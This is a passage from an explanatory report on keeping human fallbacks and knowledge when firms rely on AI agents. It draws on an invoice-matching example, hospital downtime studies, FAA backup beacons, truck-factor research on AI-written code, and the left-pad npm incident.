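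The firm sets aside 300 older invoices. In 240 of them, the invoice, the order and the delivery record agree, and the other 60 need one of the learned rules. The second program has to get 294 right (98%). The firm first tests the program with only the exported matches, which give each invoice number, the corresponding order number and the result. It then repeats the test with the 40 rules written out in plain language.

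| Invoices handled correctly | Matches only | Matches and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Documents agree (240) | 240 | 240 |
| Learned rule needed (60) | 12 | 57 |
| Total (300) | 252 (84%) | 297 (99%) |

The export that contains only the matches fails. When the bottle supplier bills for 10 boxes and the warehouse records 120 bottles, the quantities differ, so the second program holds the invoice. The old matches show that the clerks approved similar invoices, but not why. At this rate, 144 of the firm's 900 monthly invoices would be handled incorrectly after a move. At ten minutes each, fixing them would take 24 hours of staff time a month, and the clerks would have other jobs by then.

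A capable AI model might infer some of the missing rules if the export included the original invoices and delivery records. For example, it could detect that one supplier's quantities always differ by a factor of 12. The firm can test this by adding those documents and running the 300 invoices again. Inference is less reliable for rare cases. If a clerk once approved an invoice that was 5% too high, the matches don't show whether that was a standing agreement or a one-off favour.

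The proposal needs only a small change to pass. Each time the agent learns a rule, it could write the rule in plain language to a text file next to the CSV file, with the date, the reason and an example invoice. It could still keep a working copy in the provider's memory format. The clerks could read the text file and object to any rule they think is wrong, which they can't easily do with a format that only the provider's software opens.

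Nobody can know when the decision is made whether the agent will still be writing every new rule to the file a year later, so the firm should repeat the test periodically with recent invoices. It can also run the original 300 through the current system every month. If the agent used to get 298 right and now gets 280, the provider may have changed its model, and the firm has found the gradual decline that Shelby warns about.

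If the firm rehearses on a free trial version, it should ask about exports before it starts. The Data Act's switching rights don't cover trial versions of this kind, so the provider might have no duty under that chapter to release the 40 rules the clerks spent a month teaching the agent.

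## Manual fallbacks: hospital downtime and the aviation backup network

Leaving a supplier under the Data Act can take three months, so the right to leave doesn't help a firm when its supplier's system suddenly stops. The firm then needs a fallback, which is another way, often manual, to keep a service running when the usual component fails. A firm that automates a task usually has a fallback at first, because the people who did the work by hand still work there and remember how. Whether it stays usable depends on what the firm does next. Hospitals often have paper procedures that staff hardly ever use. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, chose which of its old radio beacons to keep as a backup and published the rule it used.

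### Hospitals without their electronic records

Hospitals call a period without their computer systems "downtime". Cyberattacks and ordinary software faults can both cause it. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 US hospitals in July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world.

In a 2018 study, researchers searched 80,381 patient-safety reports and found 76 that explicitly involved downtime of electronic records. In 35 of these (46%), the hospital had no downtime procedure or the staff didn't follow it. In 21 (28%), staff carried out the procedure successfully but still reported a safety event. Almost half of the 76 reports concerned laboratory orders and results. These figures don't measure how often paper procedures fail in general, because people seldom file a safety report when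 a downtime goes smoothly.

A downtime procedure is of little use to staff who don't know it exists. *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform* (2025) reports a survey at a Kenyan hospital in which 96% of respondents agreed they had received adequate training in using the electronic records, but only 27% thought there were procedures for continuing to treat patients when the records were down. Swedish operating-theatre nurses in *When is digital documentation at its best* (2025) were also unsure how they would document care if the system stopped.

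People may improvise during an outage even when they have guidance. For *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) spoke to 16 staff at an English hospital whose electronic pathology system had been down for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance, but staff relied mostly on informal workarounds. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed about whether a major incident could have happened.

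*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries. It cites Neprash and colleagues, who found that deaths among hospital patients rose by 34% to 38% during downtime caused by ransomware. Several of the fallbacks in the review had weaknesses that would have been hard to notice by reading the procedure. Some hospitals kept their protocols for urgent conditions on the intranet and lost access to them along with their other systems. When cloud-based chemotherapy systems failed, clinicians had to reconstruct doses from memory. Junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with paper.

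Sending patients elsewhere is another fallback, but it works only if neighbouring hospitals have room. Pham and colleagues, also cited in the review, studied people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to hospitals near one that was attacked. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack.

The evidence on overall harm is mixed. Staff usually report adverse events through the computer system that the attack has disabled, so the published studies probably miss some of them. One of the more rigorous studies in the review, by Zhao and colleagues, found no difference in mortality or length of stay between years with and without an attack, but yearly averages could hide a few weeks of worse outcomes.

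Paper sometimes works well as a fallback. In July 2025, a cyberattack forced a psychiatric hospital in Oberhausen, Germany, to suspend electronic prescribing. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, reviewed the records of 250 inpatients over two weekends of paper prescribing and the month that followed. They found two minor copying errors.

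A London critical-care unit had much more trouble. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (*A review of prescribing & administration errors*, 2019) checked the paper charts of 47 patients after an unplanned downtime and found 26 medication errors, about one for every two patients, and one missing allergy record. The two teams counted errors differently, and critically ill patients usually receive more drugs, so the rates are not directly comparable. But a reviewer can't assume that a fallback that works on one ward would work on another.

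### The beacons behind satellite navigation

Most aircraft in the US now navigate by GPS. Before GPS, pilots relied on ground beacons called VORs ("very high frequency omnidirectional range"). A receiver in the aircraft works out its direction from the beacon, so the pilot can fly from one beacon to the next. As GPS took over, the Federal Aviation Administration no longer needed every VOR for everyday navigation, but it kept a smaller set, the "minimum operational network", for use when GPS fails.

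GPS sometimes fails. *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026) describes a medical aircraft that crashed in New Mexico in May 2026, killing all four people on board. The aircraft had lost GPS during military jamming exercises nearby. Investigators had not determined the cause by November.

The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) sets out the rule for choosing the beacons. It has two main requirements for the contiguous United States:

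- Wherever an aircraft is, there must be an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 km) where it can land by instruments without GPS.
- Aircraft must be able to receive a beacon's signal at 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) above the ground and higher.

The FAA also decided to keep most beacons in the western mountains and those needed by the military or for international ocean routes. Its working group chose the airports first, then the beacons that pilots would need to land there, and then extra beacons to fill gaps in coverage at 5,000 feet. Where either of two nearby airports would be enough, the group generally picked the one that required fewer beacons.

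The chosen landing procedures must also work without radar and several other navigation aids, so that a pilot who has lost GPS doesn't depend on those systems either. The hospitals that kept their emergency protocols on the intranet had no such safeguard. According to *VOR Minimum Operational Network*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the network has 190 airports, and a few rural areas in the West are more than 100 nautical miles from any of them.

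The FAA planned to remove 303 beacons. Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, reports that it had removed 215 by April 2026 and that a shortage of funds would end the programme's removals on 9 July. Before removing a beacon, the FAA publishes a notice describing the effect on air traffic and asks for comments. In a rule on the beacon at Muncie, Indiana, the FAA (2026) explained that the beacon wasn't needed for the backup service.

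Anyone with a map of the beacons and their ranges can check the coverage rule, so coverage counts as "computable from a model" in the terms used for indicators. But the result is only as accurate as the map. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) attributes the remaining gaps to limits in the beacons' coverage, which test flights exposed, and to the programme's early end. There are so many local restrictions and broken beacons that pilots can't all be expected to work out where the gaps are. The FAA's *Charting Group Minutes* (2026) record an April debate about how to inform pilots of the gaps. Several participants opposed printing them on charts, partly because a pilot might trust the chart and overlook a recent outage.

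The beacons are also wearing out. Lawrence reports that most are more than 30 years old and that the FAA has no contract for replacements. One option under consideration is to strip parts from some beacons to repair others. Deliberately keeping a fallback therefore means paying for it for as long as people might need it.

### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

Shelby proposes a framework for deciding which AI systems need a fallback and how much attention each deserves. It divides dependencies into three classes:

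- Substitutable: the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- Degradable: the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for example by hand, within the interruption that the firm can tolerate.
- Irreducible: the firm has no workable fallback, so losing the AI system means losing the service.

The firm also rates how critical the AI system is to an important service. The two ratings together give four tiers.

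| Tier | How critical | Class | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a limit for running without the AI system and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Monitor it, and make sure critical services don't start to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

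The table has no place for a less critical system with a manual fallback, though Tier 4 seems the obvious one.

Shelby's central claim is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. In Shelby's view, oversight counts as a control only if the firm has enough people to do the work, they can still do it without the AI system, and they practise often enough. If the firm has dismantled the manual process or let it decay, the dependency is irreducible, regardless of what the firm has documented.

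One of Shelby's examples is a firm that replaces a fixed set of rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. The model belongs in Tier 1 if the firm has shut down the old rules engine and has no other way to monitor payments without AI, and in Tier 2 if the firm keeps a maintained set of rules that could take over in time. The model may be the same, and equally accurate, in both cases. The tier depends on the decision to shut down the old engine, which a reviewer can see in the project plan.

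A fallback can also shrink without any such decision. In another example, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' questions and is in Tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could take over. As the firm cuts the centre's staff to save money, the assistant gradually moves towards Tier 1.

The framework is a proposal, which Shelby supports with simplified examples rather than a trial. It leaves the firm to decide what counts as "acceptable" effort and time. The hospital evidence partly supports the claim about resources, since so many staff either had no procedure or didn't use it. The Oberhausen hospital shows that people can sometimes adapt quickly, but Eberlein and colleagues still suggest routine training in manual work.

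### Checking a proposed change

The framework sorts AI systems that a firm already depends on. An agent that proposes a change can ask similar questions earlier, while the old way of working still exists. It can go through its planned actions, or a reviewer can do so, with these questions:

1. Does the change delete or archive a written procedure? An archive that the staff can't open is little better than deletion.
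2. Does it disable the old job, meaning the program or routine that did the work before? A paused program is easy to restart, but only if it still receives current data.
3. Does it revoke anyone's access to the files or software they would need?
4. Does it reassign the people who did the work?
5. Does the fallback need the component it is supposed to replace? A procedure stored in the failed system is useless, as the hospitals found.
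6. When did someone last use the fallback for real work or in a drill?
7. Can the fallback restart within the tolerated interruption, and can it then keep up with the work?

The agent can usually answer the first three questions from its planned commands, which show whether it will delete a file, stop a program or change a permission. Managers often reassign people in conversation with each other, so the agent has to ask about that. It can estimate from the logs when people last used the fallback, but a complete drill may look the same in the logs as someone opening a file out of curiosity.

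The removal may also come long after the change that leads to it. Many firms automatically close accounts that nobody has used for some months, so a firm could close the old accounts even if the agent leaves them alone. A reviewer should therefore ask what will happen to the old method once nobody uses it, as well as what the agent intends to do to it.

If the agent finds that its proposal would remove a fallback, it can propose the removal separately. The firm can then approve the new system and wait to see how often it fails before deciding whether to remove the old one. Similarly, the FAA gives separate notice for each beacon it proposes to remove, so people who rely on that beacon can object beforehand.

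### Invoice matching and the five-day limit

The agent in the running example would archive the written procedure and free the two clerks for other work. Both removals are in the proposal, so the agent can find them without asking anyone. The proposal doesn't mention the clerks' access or whether the shared CSV file will stay up to date, so a reviewer should ask about both.

Today the clerks' method is the normal way to match invoices, and they last used it yesterday. If the firm approves the proposal and keeps that method usable, it will have two ways to do the job, which is better than the baseline of depending on the clerks alone. If it approves the proposal as written, it will exchange one dependency for another.

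The clerks have to be the fallback here, because the firm couldn't switch to a second AI provider quickly enough. By the earlier estimate, rebuilding the rules from the first provider's format would take 300 hours, or five days for eight people working full time.

Suppose 45 invoices arrive each working day, and the agent stops on a Monday morning. Someone must match Monday's invoices by the end of Friday, Tuesday's by the end of the following Monday, and so on. The staff notice on Tuesday that the results are missing. The table uses invented times to compare three versions of what happens next.

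| | Proposal as written | Procedure and access kept, two clerks free | Procedure and access kept, one slower clerk free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching restarts | The next Monday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Time per invoice | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Invoices matched per day | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| First missed deadline | Friday of the first week | None | Thursday of the second week |

In the first version, the firm spends four days finding the procedure, reopening accounts and releasing the clerks from their new jobs, so Monday's invoices are already late when matching restarts. In the second version, the clerks clear the backlog by Thursday evening.

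The third version is easy to mistake for a success because the clerk, who starts on Wednesday, meets every deadline for more than a week. But 45 invoices arrive each day and the clerk can match only 30, so the backlog grows until 15 invoices miss their deadline on the second Thursday. Nobody would notice the problem if the agent were back within a few days, but an outage as long as the English hospital's three weeks would expose it.

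The agent can do this arithmetic when it makes the proposal, but it has to guess how fast the clerks will be by then and whether their new managers will release them at the end of the financial year. Files can show that someone is about to remove the fallback, but the firm has to run a drill to find out whether the fallback works.

A drill can give the firm numbers to compare with its limit. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (2024) describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for 90 minutes to upgrade it. Staff used an emergency prescribing system instead and issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each. The shutdown began at two in the morning and staff had advance warning, so a sudden failure on a busy afternoon would probably go less smoothly.

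Once a month, the firm could have the clerks match one day's invoices by hand, using only the procedure and their own accounts, without seeing the agent's results. At ten minutes an invoice, this would take 7.5 hours, or 5% of the 150 hours the agent saves. The firm should record how long the clerks take to start and how many invoices they match in a day. It should also compare their results with the agent's, which may reveal mistakes by either. Some drills should be unannounced, because much of the work in a real outage is reaching the clerks.

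The firm would learn very little from a drill before approval, because the clerks still match invoices every day. A drill becomes useful once they have been away from the work for a while. The firm can make approval conditional on scheduling that drill, perhaps for three months after the agent starts, and keep the procedure and the clerks' accounts in place at least until then.

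## Sole knowledge holders: the truck factor and AI-written code

A manual fallback works only if somebody still knows how to do the job. Software developers have long worried about projects where only one person does. In 1994, an employee of a US government standards institute told the Python mailing list about a meeting that had gone badly. The main objection to using Python was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum, and people at the meeting wanted to know whether the language would survive if he disappeared.

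The truck factor, or bus factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimates it automatically from the record of who changed which file. The method assumes that people understand the code they have written, an assumption that has become harder to make as AI writes more code. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Google's chief executive wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

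### How the algorithm works

Most software projects keep their files in a version-control system such as Git, which records every change and who made it. The algorithm lists the project's own source files, leaving out documentation and code from other projects, and merges accounts that belong to the same developer. It then scores each developer's authorship of each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 · F + 0.164 · D − 0.321 · ln(1 + A)

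F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. D is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and A is the number that everyone else has made. A developer counts as an expert on the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

Next, the algorithm removes the developer who is an expert on the most files and checks how many files still have an expert. It repeats this until over half the files have no expert. The truck factor is the number of developers it has removed.

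In an invented project with six files, Ana created the file "matching" and has changed it five times, and Ben has changed it three times. Ana scores 4.77 and Ben 3.21, so Ana is the only expert. The table shows the experts on all six files before and after Ben makes two more changes to "matching".

| File | Experts now | Experts after Ben's two changes |
|---|---|---|
| import | Ana | Ana |
| prices | Ana | Ana |
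| login | Ana | Ana |
| matching | Ana | Ana and Ben |
| payments | Ben | Ben |
| reports | Chloe | Chloe |

At present, removing Ana leaves four of the six files without an expert, so the truck factor is 1. After the two changes, Ben's score for "matching" rises to 3.54, which is 76% of Ana's new score of 4.64, and Ben becomes an expert too. Removing Ana then leaves exactly half the files without an expert, so the algorithm also removes Ben, after which only "reports" has an expert. The truck factor is now 2, even if Ben's two changes only corrected spelling mistakes.

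### What the truck factor showed in 2016

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Of these, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and 31% had a factor of 2, so roughly two-thirds depended on one or two people. The Linux kernel had the highest truck factor, at 57.

The result depends heavily on which files the algorithm includes. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they excluded them.

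The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether the estimates were right. Developers from 58 projects gave a clear answer, and those from 49 agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified the main authors. Some of the others complained that it still listed founders who had moved on. It did so because its formula gives creating a file as much weight as nearly seven later changes.

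Developers were less sure that losing these people would put the project in trouble. Those on only 30 of 57 projects agreed even partly, and most of the others said that someone else could take over. PocketHub, an app whose single main author had written most of its files, became almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it. Homebrew Cask lost its main author and carried on. One of its developers credited thorough documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers. A reviewer can therefore use a truck factor to see who holds the knowledge now, but not how easily others could acquire it. When the researchers asked what would soften the loss of a main author, documentation was by far the most common answer.

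### Discounting code that came from ChatGPT

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, Cury and Avelino (2025) examined what would happen to truck factors if developers got no credit for code they had copied from ChatGPT. To get a realistic figure for how much developers copy, they found 2,094 files on GitHub in which developers had linked to the ChatGPT conversations they used. They compared the code in each conversation with the lines the developer had added along with the link, counting only exact matches. The average share of copied code was 39%, and the median was 31%.

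Most of these files came from small projects with a single contributor, where a truck factor means little. Cury and Avelino therefore simulated the effect on 24 of GitHub's most popular projects. They randomly picked 10% to 50% of each developer's files and removed 39% of the lines the developer had added to them. They used a newer expertise score based on how many lines the developer added, who created the file, how long it is and how recently the developer changed it.

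With half the files affected, the average expertise score fell about 4%, from 2.842 to 2.716. The truck factors were more sensitive. Five scenarios for 24 projects gave 120 truck factors, and 87 differed from the project's original one. All but one of those were lower, with a median fall of two people. With half the files affected, Microsoft's code editor VS Code went from 18 to 16, and the web framework Laravel went from 212 to 173. Part of the change probably comes from which files the simulation picked. The truck factor of Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, dropped from 845 to 632 with 10% of files affected, but only to 641 with 50%.

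The expertise score fell only slightly because the formula includes added lines as 0.232 · ln(1 + lines). Removing 39% of a large contribution lowers the score by about 0.232 · ln(1/0.61), or 0.11, whatever the contribution's exact size. Removing 90% would lower it by about 0.53, so a developer with the average score would keep about four-fifths of it even if ChatGPT had written nine-tenths of their lines. That developer would probably understand the file noticeably less well than before, but the simulation can't confirm this because it measured only changes in the score.

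### Wheeler's argument against repairing the metric

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no discount of this kind can fix the truck factor. For most of the history of programming, people had to write the code that entered a project, and writing it usually forced them to work out what it should do, so authorship was a reasonable sign of understanding. When an agent writes the code and a person merges it into the project, the record looks the same whether that person studied the code, skimmed it or never opened it.

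One could give more weight to carefully reviewed changes or subtract the agent's lines. Wheeler replies that these remedies only recalculate from a record that no longer contains the necessary information. A developer may thoroughly understand a module they have read but never changed, or may merge a whole module without understanding any of it.

Wheeler offers no new data for this argument, and authorship was an imperfect proxy for knowledge of the code long before AI. Wheeler accepts that people have always forgotten their own code and pasted in code they didn't understand. A developer of the Clojure language told Avelino and colleagues that even an author returns to old code with "essentially fresh eyes". The disagreement is about how well authorship still indicates who understands the code, and Wheeler argues that for AI-written code it doesn't indicate this at all.

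Wheeler predicts that, among systems largely written by AI, those with a high truck factor but little measured understanding should cope badly with unfamiliar failures. Repairs should take longer, and more first attempts should fail. Wheeler says nobody can run this test yet, because nobody can measure understanding across a whole team. But researchers could run part of it without that measure, by comparing truck factors with repair times in AI-written systems and in older ones. If the truck factor predicts repair times equally well in both, Wheeler's argument is wrong by its own standard.

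### How well people understand code that AI wrote for them

Two 2026 experiments give a more direct answer. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academic staff and professional developers to each write one short program alone and another with an AI chat assistant. Participants were not told that their understanding would be tested afterwards. The researchers then planted four errors in each of these programs and five in a program the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

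| | Wrote alone | Wrote with AI | Had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

The participants understood the AI-assisted program less well than their own work, but much better than the unfamiliar one. Being listed as the author of AI-assisted code therefore still indicated some understanding of it, at least when the program was short and the person had to write prompts and correct the output until it passed the tests. Participants who relied heavily on the generated code, and who pasted the task description into the chat instead of writing their own prompts, took longer to find the errors. One of them said they stopped checking once the tests passed.

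In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web-based variation on noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent that edited their files directly, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students who used the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

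When everyone then had to extend the game without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. The agent's users had better code to start from, which roughly made up for their weaker understanding. A manager who looked only at the finished games would not have noticed that weakness.

Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let the changes through automatically. This is weak evidence, because the groups had only seven and six students and the file-by-file group knew more about web programming to begin with. But it does suggest that Wheeler is too quick to dismiss weighting by review. Even the file-by-file group averaged less than the chatbot group, who had to write their own code.

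In real projects, people seem to review agents' work more often than they used to. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for changes that people wrote. But for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, so at best one person understands each of those changes. The figure for human changes was 21.5%. The reviews may also be shallow. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of the developers surveyed agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

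A low truck factor is still a good reason to look more closely, because few people have even worked with the code. A high truck factor is no longer reassuring when agents have written much of the project.

### Can a named person predict, locate and explain?

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts by people who work in software. They conclude that gaps in understanding can build up unnoticed behind code that works and passes its tests. They also point out that it doesn't matter if one developer fails to understand something, provided that a colleague does. A reviewer should therefore ask for the name of a person who understands each part of the work, and then give that person three tasks:

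- Predict what the system will do with a case they have not seen before.
- Locate the place where they would make a particular change.
- Explain why the system works as it does and not in some other obvious way.

Wheeler recommends this kind of evidence but does not propose a test. The experiments offer some models. Balepur and colleagues used an AI model to fill in question templates with parts of each student's code. For example, they asked what the website would do if a loop skipped the last row of the board. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes a four-question quiz on each piece of code, limited to two to three minutes to discourage participants from waiting until the quiz to read the code. A firm could also plant errors in a copy of the system, as Oertel and colleagues did, and count how many the person finds.

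Asking people how well they understand the system is easier than testing them, and their answers are somewhat informative. In both experiments, people who rated their understanding higher also tended to perform better. However, 18 of the 33 participants who gave ratings in Oertel and colleagues' study rated their understanding of the AI-assisted program the same as that of the program they wrote alone, although the group as a whole did worse on the AI-assisted one. Wheeler warns that people can learn to pass a comprehension test without understanding much, so the questions should change from one test to the next.

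### Can someone restart the work from the documents alone?

If the named person leaves, a successor has only what the firm has written down. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much written notes help, using AI agents as both predecessor and successor. They interrupted one coding agent partway through a task and had a second agent continue from the same files. Sometimes the second agent also received notes on the first agent's work or a complete log of it.

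Notes reduced the second agent's median number of steps by 20% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of notes, and the complete log reduced it by 57% to 59%. The effect on the second agent's success rate was smaller. For two of the three models, the improvement from notes was too small to rule out chance.

An agent given only the files took the most steps when its predecessor had just changed something in response to a failed test. It could see the change, but not what had failed or why. A human successor may work differently, but would lack the same information. Good documentation should therefore include failed attempts and the reasons for decisions, as well as the current instructions.

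The most direct test is to ask a colleague who has never done the work to complete a real case from the documents. The people who do the work now would be poor testers, because they will fill any gaps from memory without noticing.

### What exists only in the agent's memory?

*Agentic process evidence* notes that existing checks on software changes rely on an author who can answer questions later, but once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. What is saved from the session depends on the product. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands keep nothing from one session to the next, Cline and Gemini CLI save rules they have learned, and OpenCode saves whole sessions. A reviewer can usually look up what a product saves before approving a change.

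An experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) shows what a firm could lose along with that memory. The researchers built a project with two equivalent login modules, only one of which the team had approved. That decision was recorded only in the agent's memory, not in the code. Agents without access to the memory chose the wrong module every time, and agents with access never did. A stronger model did no better than a weaker one because neither could infer the decision from the files, and a skilled new employee couldn't either.

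The remedy is to store such decisions where people can read them. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that agents read a shared record of decisions and the reasons for them at the start of every session and add to it at the end. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) keeps this kind of record in a plain-text log that also includes attempts and fixes.

Credentials need separate treatment because passwords should not go in a shared log. The reviewer can list every account the agent will use and check that at least one person can sign in to each one or reset it without the agent's help.

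### From two clerks to none

In the running example, either of the two clerks can match any invoice, so the firm would lose the knowledge only if it lost both. Its truck factor for this work is therefore 2. The agent's proposal would give both clerks other jobs and keep any new rules in the provider's memory format, so the truck factor could fall even if neither clerk resigned.

Suppose the agent starts with the 40 rules that the clerks taught it in the rehearsal, then learns five more a month on its own (an invented rate). After nine months it has 85 rules, and the clerks know 40 of them, or 47%. If we treat each rule as a file, the truck factor is zero, because over half the rules have no human expert even before anyone leaves. The clerks could still match most invoices, since most need no special rule, but nobody at the firm could do the whole job. This calculation optimistically assumes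 that the clerks forget nothing in nine months.

An authorship record could easily hide the problem. Suppose the firm also has the agent write its rules to a text file, and one clerk approves the new ones each month with a single click. The file's history could then show that clerk's name beside every rule, including ones the clerk has never read.

The agent can detect the gap when it makes its decision, because its proposal assigns nobody to learn the new rules. To keep two people who know the work, the firm could have both clerks study each new rule with an example invoice. At ten minutes a rule, this would take them a combined 100 minutes a month, about 1% of the time the agent saves. The result from Balepur and colleagues suggests that people learn less from approving work than from doing it. So it may be better to show a clerk the invoices that caused the problem, let the clerk write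 the rule, and have the agent test it on past invoices.

Every few months, a manager could ask the clerks about recent rules. For the haulage company's 2% fuel allowance, the manager might ask whether the agent would pay an invoice that is 3% too high, which rule the clerk would change if the firm raised the limit to 4%, and why the allowance does not apply to other suppliers. The manager could also give the procedure and the rules file to someone from another department and ask them to match one day's 45 invoices. If that person gets stuck on a part-delivery, the clerks can add the missing explanation while they still remember it.

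## Growing numbers of dependents: left-pad and shared software components

A component's truck factor is the number of people who understand it, and its fan-in is the number of other components or processes that depend on it. A component can have a truck factor of 1 and a fan-in in the thousands. In March 2016, many JavaScript programmers discovered that they relied on such a component, left-pad.

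### The withdrawal of left-pad

JavaScript programmers share pieces of code, called packages, through a public registry run by the company npm. One tiny package, left-pad, added spaces or other characters to the start of a text to reach a chosen length. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had also published a package called "kik". The messaging company Kik wanted that name, and npm decided in Kik's favour. Koçulu then withdrew "kik" and 272 other packages, including left-pad.

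According to npm's account, hundreds of attempts a minute to fetch packages from the registry began failing shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March, as developers' computers tried to build or install programs. Within ten minutes, another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical left-pad as version 1.0.0. Many builds still failed because they got left-pad through a package called line-numbers, which accepted only version 0.0.3. By 4:55 p.m., npm had restored that version from a backup, which it had never done for a withdrawn package.

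Line-numbers was a direct dependent of left-pad. The popular programming tool Babel received left-pad through line-numbers, so Babel and every project that used it were indirect (or transitive) dependents. Most of these projects' owners had never chosen left-pad. Indirect dependence is normal in software. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten registries. The Java projects depended directly on an average of 5.4 packages and indirectly on another 74.9. For the npm projects, the averages were 30.9 and 52.8.

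Koçulu (2024), in *left-pad*, recalls that npm showed authors no usage statistics and that about 90% of his packages had almost no activity on GitHub. An ordinary user therefore couldn't know what a withdrawal would break. npm was better placed to know, because its registry listed what each package depended on, but by Koçulu's account it supplied the script that removed all his packages at once. The number of dependents was "computable from a model" when Koçulu decided to withdraw them, but he did not have the model.

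### What npm's new rules could count

npm changed its rules the following week. Authors could still withdraw a version freely during its first 24 hours. After that, npm's support staff would check whether the removal would break anyone else's installation, and refuse if it would. The author could then transfer the package to someone else or ask the owners of the dependents to change their code. Many other registries didn't allow removal at all, as *A single Node of failure* points out.

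Some programmers responded by publishing packages that depended on every package in the registry, so every package had at least one dependent. npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) announced their removal on 30 March. The official count of dependents can also be too low. In an example npm invented to explain the rules, a consultancy has built its private applications on a package called superfoo for years. No package in the public registry depends on superfoo, so its official count is zero.

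Since January 2020, authors have been able to withdraw an older package themselves if it has no dependents in the public registry, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner (npm, 2020). The download limit detects some private use, but it would miss a consultancy that installs the package ten times a week.

### Fan-in and the instability ratio

Direct fan-in counts only the components that use a component themselves. Transitive fan-in also counts everything that depends on those components, at any distance. The software engineer Robert Martin combined incoming and outgoing dependencies in a ratio called instability:

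I = outgoing / (incoming + outgoing)

"Unstable" here means free to change rather than prone to crashing. A component with I = 1 depends on others but nothing depends on it, so its owner can change it without breaking other components. A component with I = 0 depends on nothing, but others depend on it.

Take an invented system of six numbered components.

| Component | Uses | Direct fan-in | Transitive fan-in | Instability |
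|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Component 1 is in a similar position to left-pad. Like component 4, it has one direct dependent, but removing it would break all five other components. Its instability would stay at 0 even if its fan-in rose from one to a thousand, so a reviewer needs the dependency counts as well as the instability ratio.

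### Criticality scores and the Python registry

Public criticality scores try to rank open-source projects by importance. The best-known comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and runs from 0 to 1. It adds information that fan-in lacks, such as how often people comment on a project's reported problems. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* gives the formula, a weighted average in which each signal S, with a threshold T, contributes

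log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T))

According to its documentation, OpenSSF's *criticality score* roughly estimates fan-in by counting how often developers mention the project in the notes they attach to code changes. The score uses the logarithm of this count, with a threshold of 500,000, so going from 100 mentions to 200 raises the signal by only about 0.05, before averaging reduces that further. The logarithm keeps a few huge projects from dominating the ranking, but it makes the score slow to reflect growth.

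OpenSSF (2023) cautions that the score mainly measures activity and that a project with a low score can still be critical. Left-pad would probably have scored low, if Koçulu's description of the packages is right.

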